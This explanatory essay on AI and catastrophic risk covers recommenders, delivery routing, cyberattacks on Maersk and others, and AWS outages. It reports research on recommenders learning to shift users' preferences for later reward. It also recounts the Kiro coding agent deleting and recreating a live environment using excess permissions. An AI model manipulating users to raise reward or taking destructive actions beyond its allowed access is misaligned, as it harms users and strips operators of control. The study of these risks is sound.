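The simplest way to train a recommender is to have it predict the next click. Engineers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. The total that it maximises is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step, such as a click, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next click counts. If γ is close to 1, a click next week is worth nearly as much as a click now, and changing the user can pay.

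In an invented example, a user clicks on 50% of gardening videos and 30% of conspiracy videos, but each conspiracy video recommended makes the next one more appealing, raising the chance of a click by 5 percentage points up to a limit of 80%. A system that maximises the next click will always recommend gardening, and will get an average of 10 clicks from 20 recommendations. A system that maximises total clicks over the same 20 recommendations will recommend conspiracy videos from the start. It gets fewer clicks at first, draws level after nine recommendations, and finishes with an average of 13.25. The software can learn to do this by trial and error, without any concept of persuasion.

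*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that setting γ to 0 may not be enough to prevent this. In a small test, software could take a larger reward now or accept a smaller one that improved its next reward. A system with γ at 0 should always take the larger reward. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several copies and periodically replaced the worst performers with variants of the best, and some of the systems began to choose the smaller reward. The outer loop compared results over longer periods, so it favoured copies that happened to improve their own later circumstances, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

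A similar effect appeared in a simple simulation of a news site, where readers drifted towards the topics they were shown and came back more often if they liked those topics. The stronger outer loops got better results partly by changing the readers. Regularly swapping the copies between groups of users removed the incentive in the small test, because a copy no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

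Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect manipulation before a company releases a recommender. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a new system. They compared the prediction with a baseline they considered safe, such as how the same users' preferences would have changed without interference, and penalised the recommender when the two differed too much. With the penalty, the recommender avoided manipulation and still generated engagement.

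All of these results come from simulations. In both papers, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change, so the software was exploiting a weakness they had built in. The results show that the incentive is real wherever people's preferences are malleable enough, but not that people's preferences are that malleable or that any company's recommender has learned to exploit them. The premise about training is plausible, though, since Chen and colleagues described a reinforcement-learning recommender running on YouTube in 2019.

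Studies of real people have tested parts of the mechanism. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more extreme content. On X, the algorithm changed which accounts users followed. Neither finding shows that software had learned to change people because doing so would improve its later results, since a system that only predicts clicks could have the same effects by accident.

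A recommendation system could do more harm if it gains from changing people than if it changes them by accident. Accidental changes have no particular direction and may fade, but a system that gains from changing people will keep finding better ways to do it as its makers give it more data and computing power. A system with a billion users can test a great many of these methods.

### From a feed to a pandemic, a war or a bad decision about AI

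Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat feeds as a risk factor. In their account, recommender systems that maximise engagement favour emotionally charged posts, help false claims to spread and push people into hostile groups. They argue that a public in that state will cope badly with dangers that require cooperation. They draw causal links from social media to pandemics, climate change and political decision-making in general. They also mention in passing that the shift in users' preferences may be part of the problem.

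A recommendation feed could worsen a pandemic in four steps: it shows people more false claims about the disease than they would otherwise see, some of them believe the claims, the believers refuse vaccines or ignore quarantine, and more people die. The last step holds for any disease that vaccines or quarantine can slow. The first is less certain. When Guess and colleagues switched people to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources went up, so the ranked feed had been showing them a smaller share. Stray and colleagues add that most users rarely see misleading material.

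The evidence is weakest for the link between seeing a claim and refusing a vaccine. People who distrust the health authorities look for posts that agree with them, so a survey would find that vaccine refusers see more misinformation even if the posts had persuaded nobody. None of the feed experiments above measured vaccination.

Feeds could make a global catastrophe considerably worse without coming close to causing one. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the covid pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths over two years, which is above the 10 million threshold for a global catastrophe. If feeds had raised that toll by 1%, they would have been responsible for about 150,000 deaths, many times the toll in Myanmar. To reach the threshold themselves, they would have to account for two thirds of all the deaths.

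**War.** Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen name nuclear war among the dangers that a misinformed public could aggravate, but their discussion of nuclear weapons covers rivalry between states, an AI arms race and cyberattacks, not feeds. To connect feeds to nuclear war, someone would have to argue that feeds make the public more hostile to a foreign country, that this hostility pushes leaders towards escalation or stops them from compromising, and that the other side responds in kind.

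The X experiment provides some support for the first step, because a ranking algorithm measurably changed Americans' views of an ongoing war in seven weeks. It made them less sympathetic to Ukraine, but it is hard to say whether that makes a wider war more or less likely. A public that cares less about an ally may restrain its own government, but it may also encourage the ally's enemy.

The step from public opinion to a leader's decision is the weakest. Leaders in a crisis may have only hours to decide, and they rely on intelligence reports and military advice that a public feed doesn't control. Leaders also shape public opinion. Feeds seem more likely to matter in the years before a crisis, by influencing who holds office and which compromises voters will forgive, though this plausible effect is almost impossible to test.

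**AI and other dangers.** The general political version of the claim is that feeds polarise voters, elected representatives become unwilling to compromise, and laws against serious dangers, which could include advanced AI, fail to pass. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss AI that escapes human control, but the specific path they give is an arms race in which developers skimp on safety. Feeds contribute to this risk only through the broader damage to politics.

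The experiments provide direct evidence about the first step, and they show a change of a point or two. The later steps depend on the country's institutions. A legislature where one party has a comfortable majority can pass laws without compromise, and a polarised legislature may still agree on a subject that hasn't become partisan. The last step is the weakest because it assumes that the blocked law would have worked, when gridlock can just as easily block a bad law.

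The three paths are hard to dismiss because they all begin with the same few companies, whose products reach billions of people. A small influence on those users could affect the response to every danger at once. That reach also makes it hard to confirm the paths, since there is no comparable world without feeds.

### Accumulation, and the rate of repair

Kasirzadeh uses a scenario set in 2040 to illustrate accumulation, in which many smaller harms leave society too weak to absorb a shock. In it, personalised propaganda has ruined public debate, and insecure household devices give criminals a way into homes and power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Civilisation survives these harms, but then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, riots follow, and regional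 conflicts grow into larger wars.

The cyberattack starts the collapse, and manipulated media then keep people from cooperating to end it. Recommender systems contribute by adapting their influence to each person's responses over a long period. This slows the recovery, which is a more modest and more believable role than causing the disaster.

The scenario requires that AI systems do damage in many areas, that damage in one area makes the others worse, and that it builds up faster than people repair it. There is good evidence for some of the separate harms. They could plausibly interact, as failures have in other systems, such as when one power station fails and overloads the next.

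The argument is weakest on how quickly societies repair the damage. Suppose AI systems add 5 arbitrary units of damage to society's institutions every year, and collapse becomes possible at 100. If people repair 20% of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 25. If they repair only 4%, it climbs toward 125 and passes 100 after about 40 years. Nobody has measured the rate of damage or repair in a real society.

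This also suggests that, within the hypothesis, feeds would matter most through their effect on repair. Repair requires people to agree that something is broken and to trust whoever offers to fix it. If feeds erode that trust, they lower the repair rate for every other kind of damage. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tried raised general trust in other people by 1.7 points out of 100, which is a small effect but one of the few measurements relevant to the question.

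Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected. She points to covid, which went from one region to a global emergency within months. The example only partly supports her argument. The pandemic spread everywhere and killed millions, but power grids, food supplies and governments mostly kept working, and researchers used the same global connections to share data and develop vaccines.

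Some critics find the hypothesis too complicated to predict anything. She replies that complexity is a reason to monitor society for warning signs and run simulations. This is a reasonable research plan, but it leaves the critical thresholds unmeasured.

### Small effects, older causes and useful feeds

Sceptics can point out that, after a decade of alarm about feeds, experiments have found effects of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Others can reply that the experiments would miss slow or rare effects, and that a feed reaches so many people that a small average change can matter, for instance in a close election. Both replies are fair, but they only leave open the possibility of serious harm. An effect too small or too slow to measure could also be zero, and anyone who claims that it leads to millions of deaths surely has the burden of proving it.

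Polarisation also has other causes. The American rise goes back four decades, and Facebook introduced its engagement ranking only in 2009, so something else must have driven most of it. Feeds could still be a risk factor without being the main cause, by adding to a trend that cable television, economic change or party politics began. But removing ranked feeds would leave most of the problem in place.

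The objection about benefits seems the most serious, because it means that feeds could reduce risk overall. Feeds distribute flood warnings and public-health advice as well as rumours. When Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, the participants knew less about the news. A full estimate would subtract the deaths that feeds prevent from the deaths they cause.

A company can usually change a feed's ranking without shutting the feed down, so it can keep the flood warnings. Stray and colleagues reduced polarisation by changing the ranking, although some of their rankings gave people worse experiences online. The usual commercial objection is that people would spend less time on a gentler feed. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

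## Delivery routing, and the shutdown of Maersk in 2017

A feed can only do damage through what people come to believe or feel, but delivery software helps to bring them food and medicine. It could harm them by sending vehicles to the wrong places, or by breaking down and leaving drivers without instructions. The danger from misrouting is small even on very pessimistic assumptions, while the danger from a breakdown is larger. Cyberattacks on the shipping company Maersk and two other firms give some idea of how long a breakdown lasts.

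### The vehicle routing problem

Engineers call a routing system's task the vehicle routing problem. Its inputs are a depot, a list of customers, the number and size of the vehicles, and the cost of travelling between each pair of places. The software returns the cheapest set of routes it can find within certain constraints. Usually every customer must get one visit, no vehicle may carry more than it can hold, and each delivery should arrive within the promised hours.

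For a single van, a simple version of the cost is

Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ + p × (total minutes late)

where cᵢⱼ is the cost of driving from stop i to stop j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the van drives straight from i to j and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty p sets how much the company minds a late minute.

Suppose a van has five deliveries in a town with a square grid of streets. Each block takes one minute to drive, and handing over a parcel takes no time.

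| Stop | Blocks east of the depot | Blocks north of the depot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 1 |

There are only 120 possible orders, so a computer can check them all. The order A, B, C, D, E takes 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 20 minutes, including the drive back, and no other order is faster. A poorly chosen order, such as C, A, D, B, E, takes 30 minutes.

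Now suppose the company has promised to reach D within 5 minutes and A within 11. None of the 20-minute routes does both. The fastest route that does, such as D, E, A, B, C, takes 24 minutes. The software will break a promise whenever that is cheaper, so its choice depends on p. If a minute of driving costs $1 and a late minute costs $3, the 24-minute route is cheapest. If a late minute costs $0.50, the software picks D, C, B, A, E, which takes 20 minutes, reaches A three minutes late and costs $21.50.

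Checking every possible route is already impractical with twenty stops, and a typical driver for the American parcel company UPS makes 140 to 160. There are about 5.7 × 10²⁶² ways to order 150 stops, and a computer that checked a trillion a second would need roughly 10²⁴³ years. Better exact methods rule out huge groups of routes at once, and given enough time they can solve some problems of this size. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) explain in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* that UPS doesn't have that time, because the driver leaves as soon as the van is full and one wasted minute per driver per day would cost the company $15 million a year. They tried an exact formulation and found it too slow.

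Companies therefore start with a reasonable route and try small changes. In the five-stop town, swapping A and B in the careless route cuts it from 30 minutes to 28. Swapping A and D then cuts it to 26, and moving D to the front cuts it to 20. On a real route, this search can get stuck on a mediocre answer that no small change improves, so some programs occasionally accept a worse route for a while because it may lead to a better one.

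### What UPS's and Meituan's software decides

UPS's routing program is called ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), and the company expected all 55,000 of its American drivers to be using it by the end of 2016. Holland and colleagues, who worked on it at UPS, write that while workers load the vans each morning, ORION computes a new route for every van once a minute, using the parcels on board, the promised delivery times and a detailed map. It decides only the order of the stops. In the version they describe, human planners still decided which parcels went in which van, with help from other software, and UPS was only starting to work on automating that step.

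The first version of ORION failed its road tests. It didn't account for how workers had loaded the van, so drivers lost time hunting for parcels. It also scheduled deliveries to businesses for the end of the day, when drivers would be going there anyway to collect outgoing parcels. The engineers fixed these problems partly by penalising routes that strayed too far from the driver's usual one. ORION avoids left turns and zigzags across busy streets, which cause accidents, only because the engineers penalised those too.

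Drivers can also overrule ORION, UPS's routing software. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, UPS encourages them to use their own judgment because one algorithm has to cover very different places. Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers do better than the software.

Meituan, a Chinese company that delivers meals and groceries, has a harder problem, because new orders arrive while its couriers are already on the road. It delivers more than 60 million orders a day with over five million couriers. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, explain how its software matches the two. Every 30 seconds, in each city, it goes through three stages:

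1. It predicts the route that a courier would take if given a particular new order. During the busiest hour this part of the software runs more than 48 million times a minute.
2. It scores how well the order suits that courier, considering lateness, extra distance and other goals.
3. It assigns orders to couriers so as to get the best total score across the city. This has to take less than 10 seconds, or the couriers will have moved too far.

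The score allows for bad luck, such as a slow kitchen. It combines a courier's average result with the average of the worst results, and gives the worst ones a weight α between 0 and 1. Suppose one courier would take 30 minutes on average but 50 in bad cases, and another would take 33 on average and 38 in bad cases. With α at 0.1, the first courier gets the order, with a score of 32 minutes against 33.5. With α at 0.5, the second gets it, with 35.5 against 40. The software raises α at lunchtime and in extreme weather.

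Meituan's software has more power over people than ORION does, because it determines who gets the work. Couriers have some right to refuse, but Meituan can limit it. When the software proposes moving an order from one courier to another, either can say no, and they turned down about 30% of these requests. But during the covid pandemic, when couriers were scarce, Meituan stopped allowing what it called "irresponsible refusals". It also changed the software to give less weight to punctuality and more to completing orders at all.

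Some logistics companies are now adding agents. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes a system that monitors data from an Amazon warehouse and suggests, for instance, where to move workers before a bottleneck forms. Amazon planned to try it at one site in Tennessee, initially for sorting parcels. A manager decides whether to follow the suggestions, so at least in that form the system is closer to ORION than to an agent running the warehouse.

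### The worst they could do with their own instructions

Even if a bug or tampering made a routing system give the most harmful instructions it could, it could still only produce lists of stops and assignments. Those could hurt people in a few ways, and we can roughly estimate the most harm each could do.

A delivery-routing AI could waste drivers' and customers' time. UPS estimated that 6% of American GDP passed through its network, which was about $1.1 trillion a year in the mid-2010s. If none of those goods arrived for a year and nobody found another carrier, the direct loss would be about a tenth of the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe. Knock-on losses could be larger, since one missing part can stop a factory. But customers would complain on the first day, and drivers would go back to their old routes.

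A delivery company's routing AI could withhold medicine. UPS delivers about 16 million parcels a day in the United States. Suppose, using invented figures, that one parcel in 1,000 holds a medicine the patient needs urgently, and that one in 100 of those patients dies if it doesn't arrive. Losing every parcel would then kill 160 people a day, and at that rate it would take 171 years to kill 10 million.

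Reckless driving is a more realistic danger. Between 2019 and 2022, a full-time Meituan courier's daily orders more than doubled, while the distance per order fell from about 2 km to 1.5 km, so a courier was riding more than 50% further each day, which means more time in traffic. Pressure to hurry could well kill people. But even if one courier in every hundred died each year from following the software's instructions, that would be 50,000 deaths a year, and most couriers would surely quit first.

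The software could also send all the drivers in an area to the same place. UPS has about 39 drivers per depot, who could cause a traffic jam, while Meituan averages about 1,700 couriers per city, who could form a dangerous crowd. If such crowds killed 100 people in each of the roughly 3,000 cities Meituan serves, all on the same day, 300,000 people would die, which is 3% of 10 million.

These ceilings are unrealistically high, yet none comes close to 10 million deaths. The main reason is that people carry out the instructions and would notice if something was wrong. Driverless vans would weaken this protection, though a van that brakes for pedestrians would still brake for them on a badly chosen route.

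The ceilings cover only what the software produces in normal use. ORION's servers also connect to other systems that UPS can't work without. An intruder who took over ORION's servers might be able to do much more than reorder deliveries, and the simplest option would be to shut everything down.

### How NotPetya stopped Maersk

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya disabled much of Maersk, the world's largest container shipping company. The attack didn't single out Maersk. That August, Maersk (2017) told investors it had traced the infection to a popular program for filing taxes in Ukraine. Attackers had tampered with the program, and Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

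NotPetya was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. It got into Windows computers through a security hole that many companies hadn't patched, then used passwords stolen from infected machines to get into patched ones. The screens showed a ransom demand, but the worm's real purpose seems to have been destruction. It attacked about 7,000 companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017).

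The worm cut off applications and data in Maersk's shipping line, port terminals and freight-forwarding arm. The company then switched off several more systems as a precaution. It never lost control of its ships, but Søren Skou, the chief executive, told investors that the affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days. The one in Los Angeles, the largest cargo terminal in that port, was shut for longer, from 27 June to 1 July.

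Staff kept cargo moving with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes while the IT department rebuilt nearly everything from scratch. According to Supply Chain Dive, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, and that this would normally take six months. Business was back to normal after about two weeks.

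Snabe also said that volume fell by only 20% and that staff handled the other 80% by hand, according to Ti Insight. He was praising his own employees at the World Economic Forum in Davos, so the figure is worth checking. A 20% drop for ten days would reduce a quarter's volume by about 2%. Maersk Line's third-quarter volume did fall by 2.5%, which Skou attributed to the recovery effort in a statement carried by a British logistics institute, CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*. The two figures roughly agree, but the shortfall may have been larger than either because the global market grew by 5% over the same period.

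Maersk first estimated the cost at $200 million to $300 million and later narrowed the estimate to $250 million to $300 million, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*. It would take more than 33,000 losses of that size to reach $10 trillion. A White House assessment put NotPetya's damage to all its victims at more than $10 billion, about the level that Bostrom and Cirkovic consider clearly too small for a global catastrophe.

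The shutdown barely affected world trade. Maersk had about 15% of the world's container-ship capacity, so losing a fifth of its volume removed roughly 3% of container shipping for ten days. NotPetya had spread through tax software and Windows, and shipping companies that it didn't reach kept operating.

### Blue Yonder and UNFI

Two later attacks affected food supplies more directly. In November 2024, ransomware hit Blue Yonder, an American firm whose software manages warehouses and staff schedules for large retailers. The British supermarket chain Morrisons had to use a backup process in its fresh-food warehouses, and some products ran short. Starbucks managers in North America had to work out their employees' hours by hand. Neither company had been hacked itself, but both depended on Blue Yonder, which makes this a small case of shared failure.

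In June 2025, intruders got into the network of United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main supplier of the American supermarket chain Whole Foods. UNFI took its systems offline, which left it unable to process orders normally, and some shops had empty shelves within days. UNFI needed about three weeks to restore its main systems, and estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. Shoppers who couldn't find something at Whole Foods could generally buy it, or something similar, at another shop nearby.

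People, not AI, planned all three attacks and carried them out with malicious software. The cases are still useful evidence, because a warehouse that has lost its software cannot operate normally, whether the cause was a criminal, a bad update or an AI agent that deleted the wrong database. They show how quickly a stoppage spreads through a company, how long repairs take and how much people can do by hand in the meantime.

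These cases are also a biased sample. All the victims survived and had the money to rebuild, and the attackers struck once and didn't sabotage the repairs.

### How long a stoppage would have to last

When food deliveries stop, people live first on the stocks in homes and shops, then on their bodies' reserves. A crude formula for how many days pass before large numbers of them die is

S + T ÷ (1 − r)

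where S is how many days the stocks last, T is how many days a person survives with no food at all, and r is the share of the food people need that still arrives. The formula assumes that people share food equally and that half the food makes the body's reserves last twice as long. In a well-fed country, S might be 14 days and T might be 50. In a place where people are already hungry, they might be 3 and 20.

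| Share of needed food that still arrives | Well-fed country | Already hungry population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 days | 23 days |
| 50% | 114 days | 43 days |
| 80% | 264 days | 103 days |

If a tenth of the people affected had died by then, the stoppage would have had to affect 100 million people, nearly a third of the population of the United States, to cause 10 million deaths. The attack on Maersk lasted about two weeks, and the one on UNFI about three. Even if UNFI had delivered nothing and the people it served had no other source of food, they would have gone without food for less than a third of the 64 days in the table.

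The formula doesn't account for babies and sick people dying much sooner, hunger making infections deadlier, or people fighting over food. But if r is a share of normal sales, the bottom row is too pessimistic for rich countries. Shops there normally sell far more food than people need to survive, so with rationing, 80% of the usual amount would feed everyone for as long as necessary.

The figures for hungry populations are more worrying. Nearly 300 million people faced acute hunger in 2024, so a disruption could put 100 million lives at risk even if it didn't affect a rich country. But few of these people get their food through anything like ORION, and they usually go hungry because of war, poverty and a lack of aid. A failure in shipping or port software would affect them mainly by delaying imported grain and food aid, some of which aid agencies can send by other routes.

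Medicine runs out faster. Someone with type 1 diabetes usually dies within days or weeks without insulin, and someone with failed kidneys usually dies within a week or two without dialysis. About 9 million people worldwide have type 1 diabetes, and about 4 million depend on dialysis or a similar treatment. To kill 10 million of these 13 million people, a stoppage would have to cut off more than three quarters of them, on every continent at once. If patients, pharmacies and clinics have a month's supply between them, the stoppage would have to last around six weeks. Hospitals also need antibiotics, anaesthetics and oxygen, so many other patients would die too, and a somewhat smaller stoppage might be enough, though it would still have to be close to worldwide.

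Both estimates assume that deliveries stop, but a routing failure wouldn't normally stop them. The roads, vans, fuel and drivers would still be there. UPS planned its deliveries largely on paper until 2003, and a driver who knows the area can do a passable round from memory. People can walk to a shop or collect their own prescriptions. Other carriers and army trucks can take over some of the work, and governments can ration food and send insulin to the patients who need it first.

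These substitutes could fail too. A driver can't buy fuel if the payment system is down, and a dispatcher can't replace the software with phone calls if the phones don't work. A failure that hit several of these services together, perhaps through a shared cloud provider, would be much more dangerous than the loss of routing alone. UPS had two mirrored data centres so that one could take over if equipment in the other broke, but a worm or a faulty update could disable both. An attacker who stayed inside the network, whether a person or a capable AI system, could keep undoing the repairs.

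The most important number in the table is r, which depends heavily on whether people still know how to do the work. Maersk managed about 80% by hand because it still employed people who had planned shipments and dealt with customers themselves. A freight company that had automated all of those jobs might manage almost nothing. If every company supplying a well-fed country had done the same, the country would have 64 days instead of 264.

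## Amazon's outages and dependence on one company's cloud

If drivers' routing software failed, they would need phone and payment services, many of which run on cloud computers rented from a few large companies. Amazon, better known as a retailer and parcel carrier, is one of these companies. Its cloud service had a serious outage in October 2025, and reporters later linked Amazon's own AI tools to other, smaller outages.

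### How a shop came to run other companies' computers

Amazon opened as an online bookshop in 1995. In 2006 it began renting out storage and computing power through what became a separate division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In this arrangement, called the cloud, AWS buys, powers and repairs the machines, and customers access them over the internet and pay for what they use.

In 2015, a brief network fault at AWS's site in the eastern United States caused problems for Netflix, according to *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015). AWS is now Amazon's most profitable division. According to GeekWire, it took in $35.6 billion in a single quarter and made an operating profit of $12.5 billion. A regulator who classified Amazon as a retailer would miss the part of its business that the most other firms depend on.

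Renting computing from a cloud company usually makes sense for each customer, but when many customers rent from the same company, they can all fail at once. Suppose a town has three hospitals, each with its own computers, which fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all three hospitals are down together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If all three move to one cloud that fails on 0.1% of days, each hospital is down a tenth as often, but all three are down together about once every three years. During those outages, an ambulance can no longer divert to another hospital in town whose computers still work.

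### October 2025: an empty address

The October 2025 failure began in DynamoDB, a database that AWS customers and many of AWS's own services use. A program that needs DynamoDB first looks up the database's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). AWS constantly adds and repairs machines, so it uses software to keep the DNS entries current. A program called the Planner writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a program called the Enactor apply them. The copies run independently at separate sites so that if one fails, the others can continue.

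AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the Enactors got in each other's way in Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
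4. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the entry went blank. New connections failed because programs could no longer find the database. The deletion also prevented the Enactors from applying any later plan, so engineers had to fix the entry by hand. They found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the entry by 2:25 am.

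Most of the outage came after DynamoDB recovered. EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, keeps a short lease on every physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Leases had been expiring for more than two hours. When the database came back, EC2 tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually slowed incoming requests and restarted some of the machines that manage the leases, which cleared the queue by 5:28 am.

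New servers then started without working network connections, because another system had its own backlog. Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, tested these half-connected servers and kept removing them and putting them back. The extra testing overloaded the system that ran the tests and set off an automatic safeguard, which took more capacity out of service until engineers switched it off at 9:36 am. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 pm, fourteen and a half hours after it began, and the original fault accounts for less than three of those hours.

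The outage stopped the messaging app Signal for hours and interrupted Amazon's own film and music streaming, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*. It also took down Alexa, Fortnite and ChatGPT. Callers to companies that run their call centres on AWS heard busy tones or silence. AWS customers couldn't open support requests for nearly three hours.

Some of the damage reached other AWS regions. For an hour and a half, customers of one AWS data service couldn't log in with a common type of account anywhere in the world, because the software in every region checked those accounts in Virginia. But servers already running stayed up, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies.

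AWS blames ordinary automation for all of this. A language model had no part in it.

### December 2025: Kiro deletes an environment

Two months later, a much smaller AWS failure did involve AI. Amazon's engineers use Kiro, an agent that writes and changes software, on Amazon's own systems. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported for the Financial Times that engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". His four sources said this took one system down for 13 hours.

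Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. In this case it had the permissions of the engineer running it, which were wider than intended. AWS gave The Stack a similar account, adding that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes that setting. AWS called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue."

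Amazon replied publicly the day after the report. It said the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and only in one of AWS's 39 regions, located in mainland China. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

The incident was trivial in scale, and nobody has shown otherwise. As for blame, an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but the role explains only why the deletion was possible. The newspaper's sources say Kiro decided that deleting a working system was a sensible repair, and Amazon didn't deny this in its reply. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates that an outsider could check.

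Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. That would also stop a careless human, which supports Amazon's claim that the missing control mattered. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", since engineers had let the agent work without intervening. The newspaper counted two, but Amazon says the second happened elsewhere in the company and had nothing to do with AWS.

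### March 2026: the shop stops selling

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's own retail site broke for about six hours, and shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. Rooprai reported for Reuters that complaints on an outage-tracking site peaked at about 22,000 and that Amazon blamed a "software code deployment". The outage was one of four severe incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

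Amazon's engineers discussed the incidents at a meeting the following Tuesday. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to Roytburg, an early version of the note traced the pattern back to the third quarter of the previous year, and someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

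Amazon then published a correction saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that AWS was not involved and denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

These statements are compatible with the note because they cover one week's outages, while the note described a trend over several months. "None involved AI-written code" is also a narrower claim than "AI played no part". Amazon says the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the wiki. The old wiki page could also have misled an engineer who read it directly, though a colleague might have remembered that it was out of date. The evidence supports only the conclusion that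 an AI tool gave bad advice once, an engineer acted on it, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread too far.

### Perrow's two conditions

Normal accident theory, which Chin applied to supply chains, came out of Charles Perrow's work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly changes the others.

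The October outage fits his theory closely. The Enactors and the clean-up each followed their rules but together erased an address, which is interactive complexity. The server leases then ran out because they needed that address, which is tight coupling. Kiro's deletion was much simpler. One agent with too much access removed one thing, and the damage stopped there because little else depended on Cost Explorer. The retail incidents are harder to classify from outside, but the briefing note's "blast radius" is engineers' slang for how much one change can break, which is a matter of coupling.

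Perrow distrusted safety devices because each one adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. AWS ran three Enactors for resilience, but this made it possible for one to overtake another, which couldn't have happened with only one. The load balancers' automatic safeguard was another safety feature that made the outage worse.

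Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was right about backups but too pessimistic about everything else. Engineers can loosen the coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and left enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. Some of AWS's repairs follow this advice. For instance, AWS is limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, so that a wrong decision does less damage.

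Coupling can also return through shared equipment. In November 2026, a routine router replacement overloaded the American aviation authority's network and led to the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). The airspace sectors were still separate, but they relied on the same network.

Perrow treated "catastrophic potential", meaning how many people an accident could kill, as separate from his two conditions, complexity and tight coupling. A film-streaming service can be as complex and tightly coupled as a reactor but have very little catastrophic potential.

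### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The largest computer failure on record did reach hospitals. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 hit an estimated 300,000, according to Data Center Dynamics.

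Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Their failure caused so much trouble because CrowdStrike's customers include many firms that run critical services, as Microsoft's David Weston pointed out in *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (Gately, 2024). Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled appointments. *Recent CrowdStrike outage* (Nadeau) reports that the failure also hit police departments and emergency call centres. The number of devices affected is therefore a poor measure of reach, since a thousand machines in emergency call centres matter more than a million home laptops.

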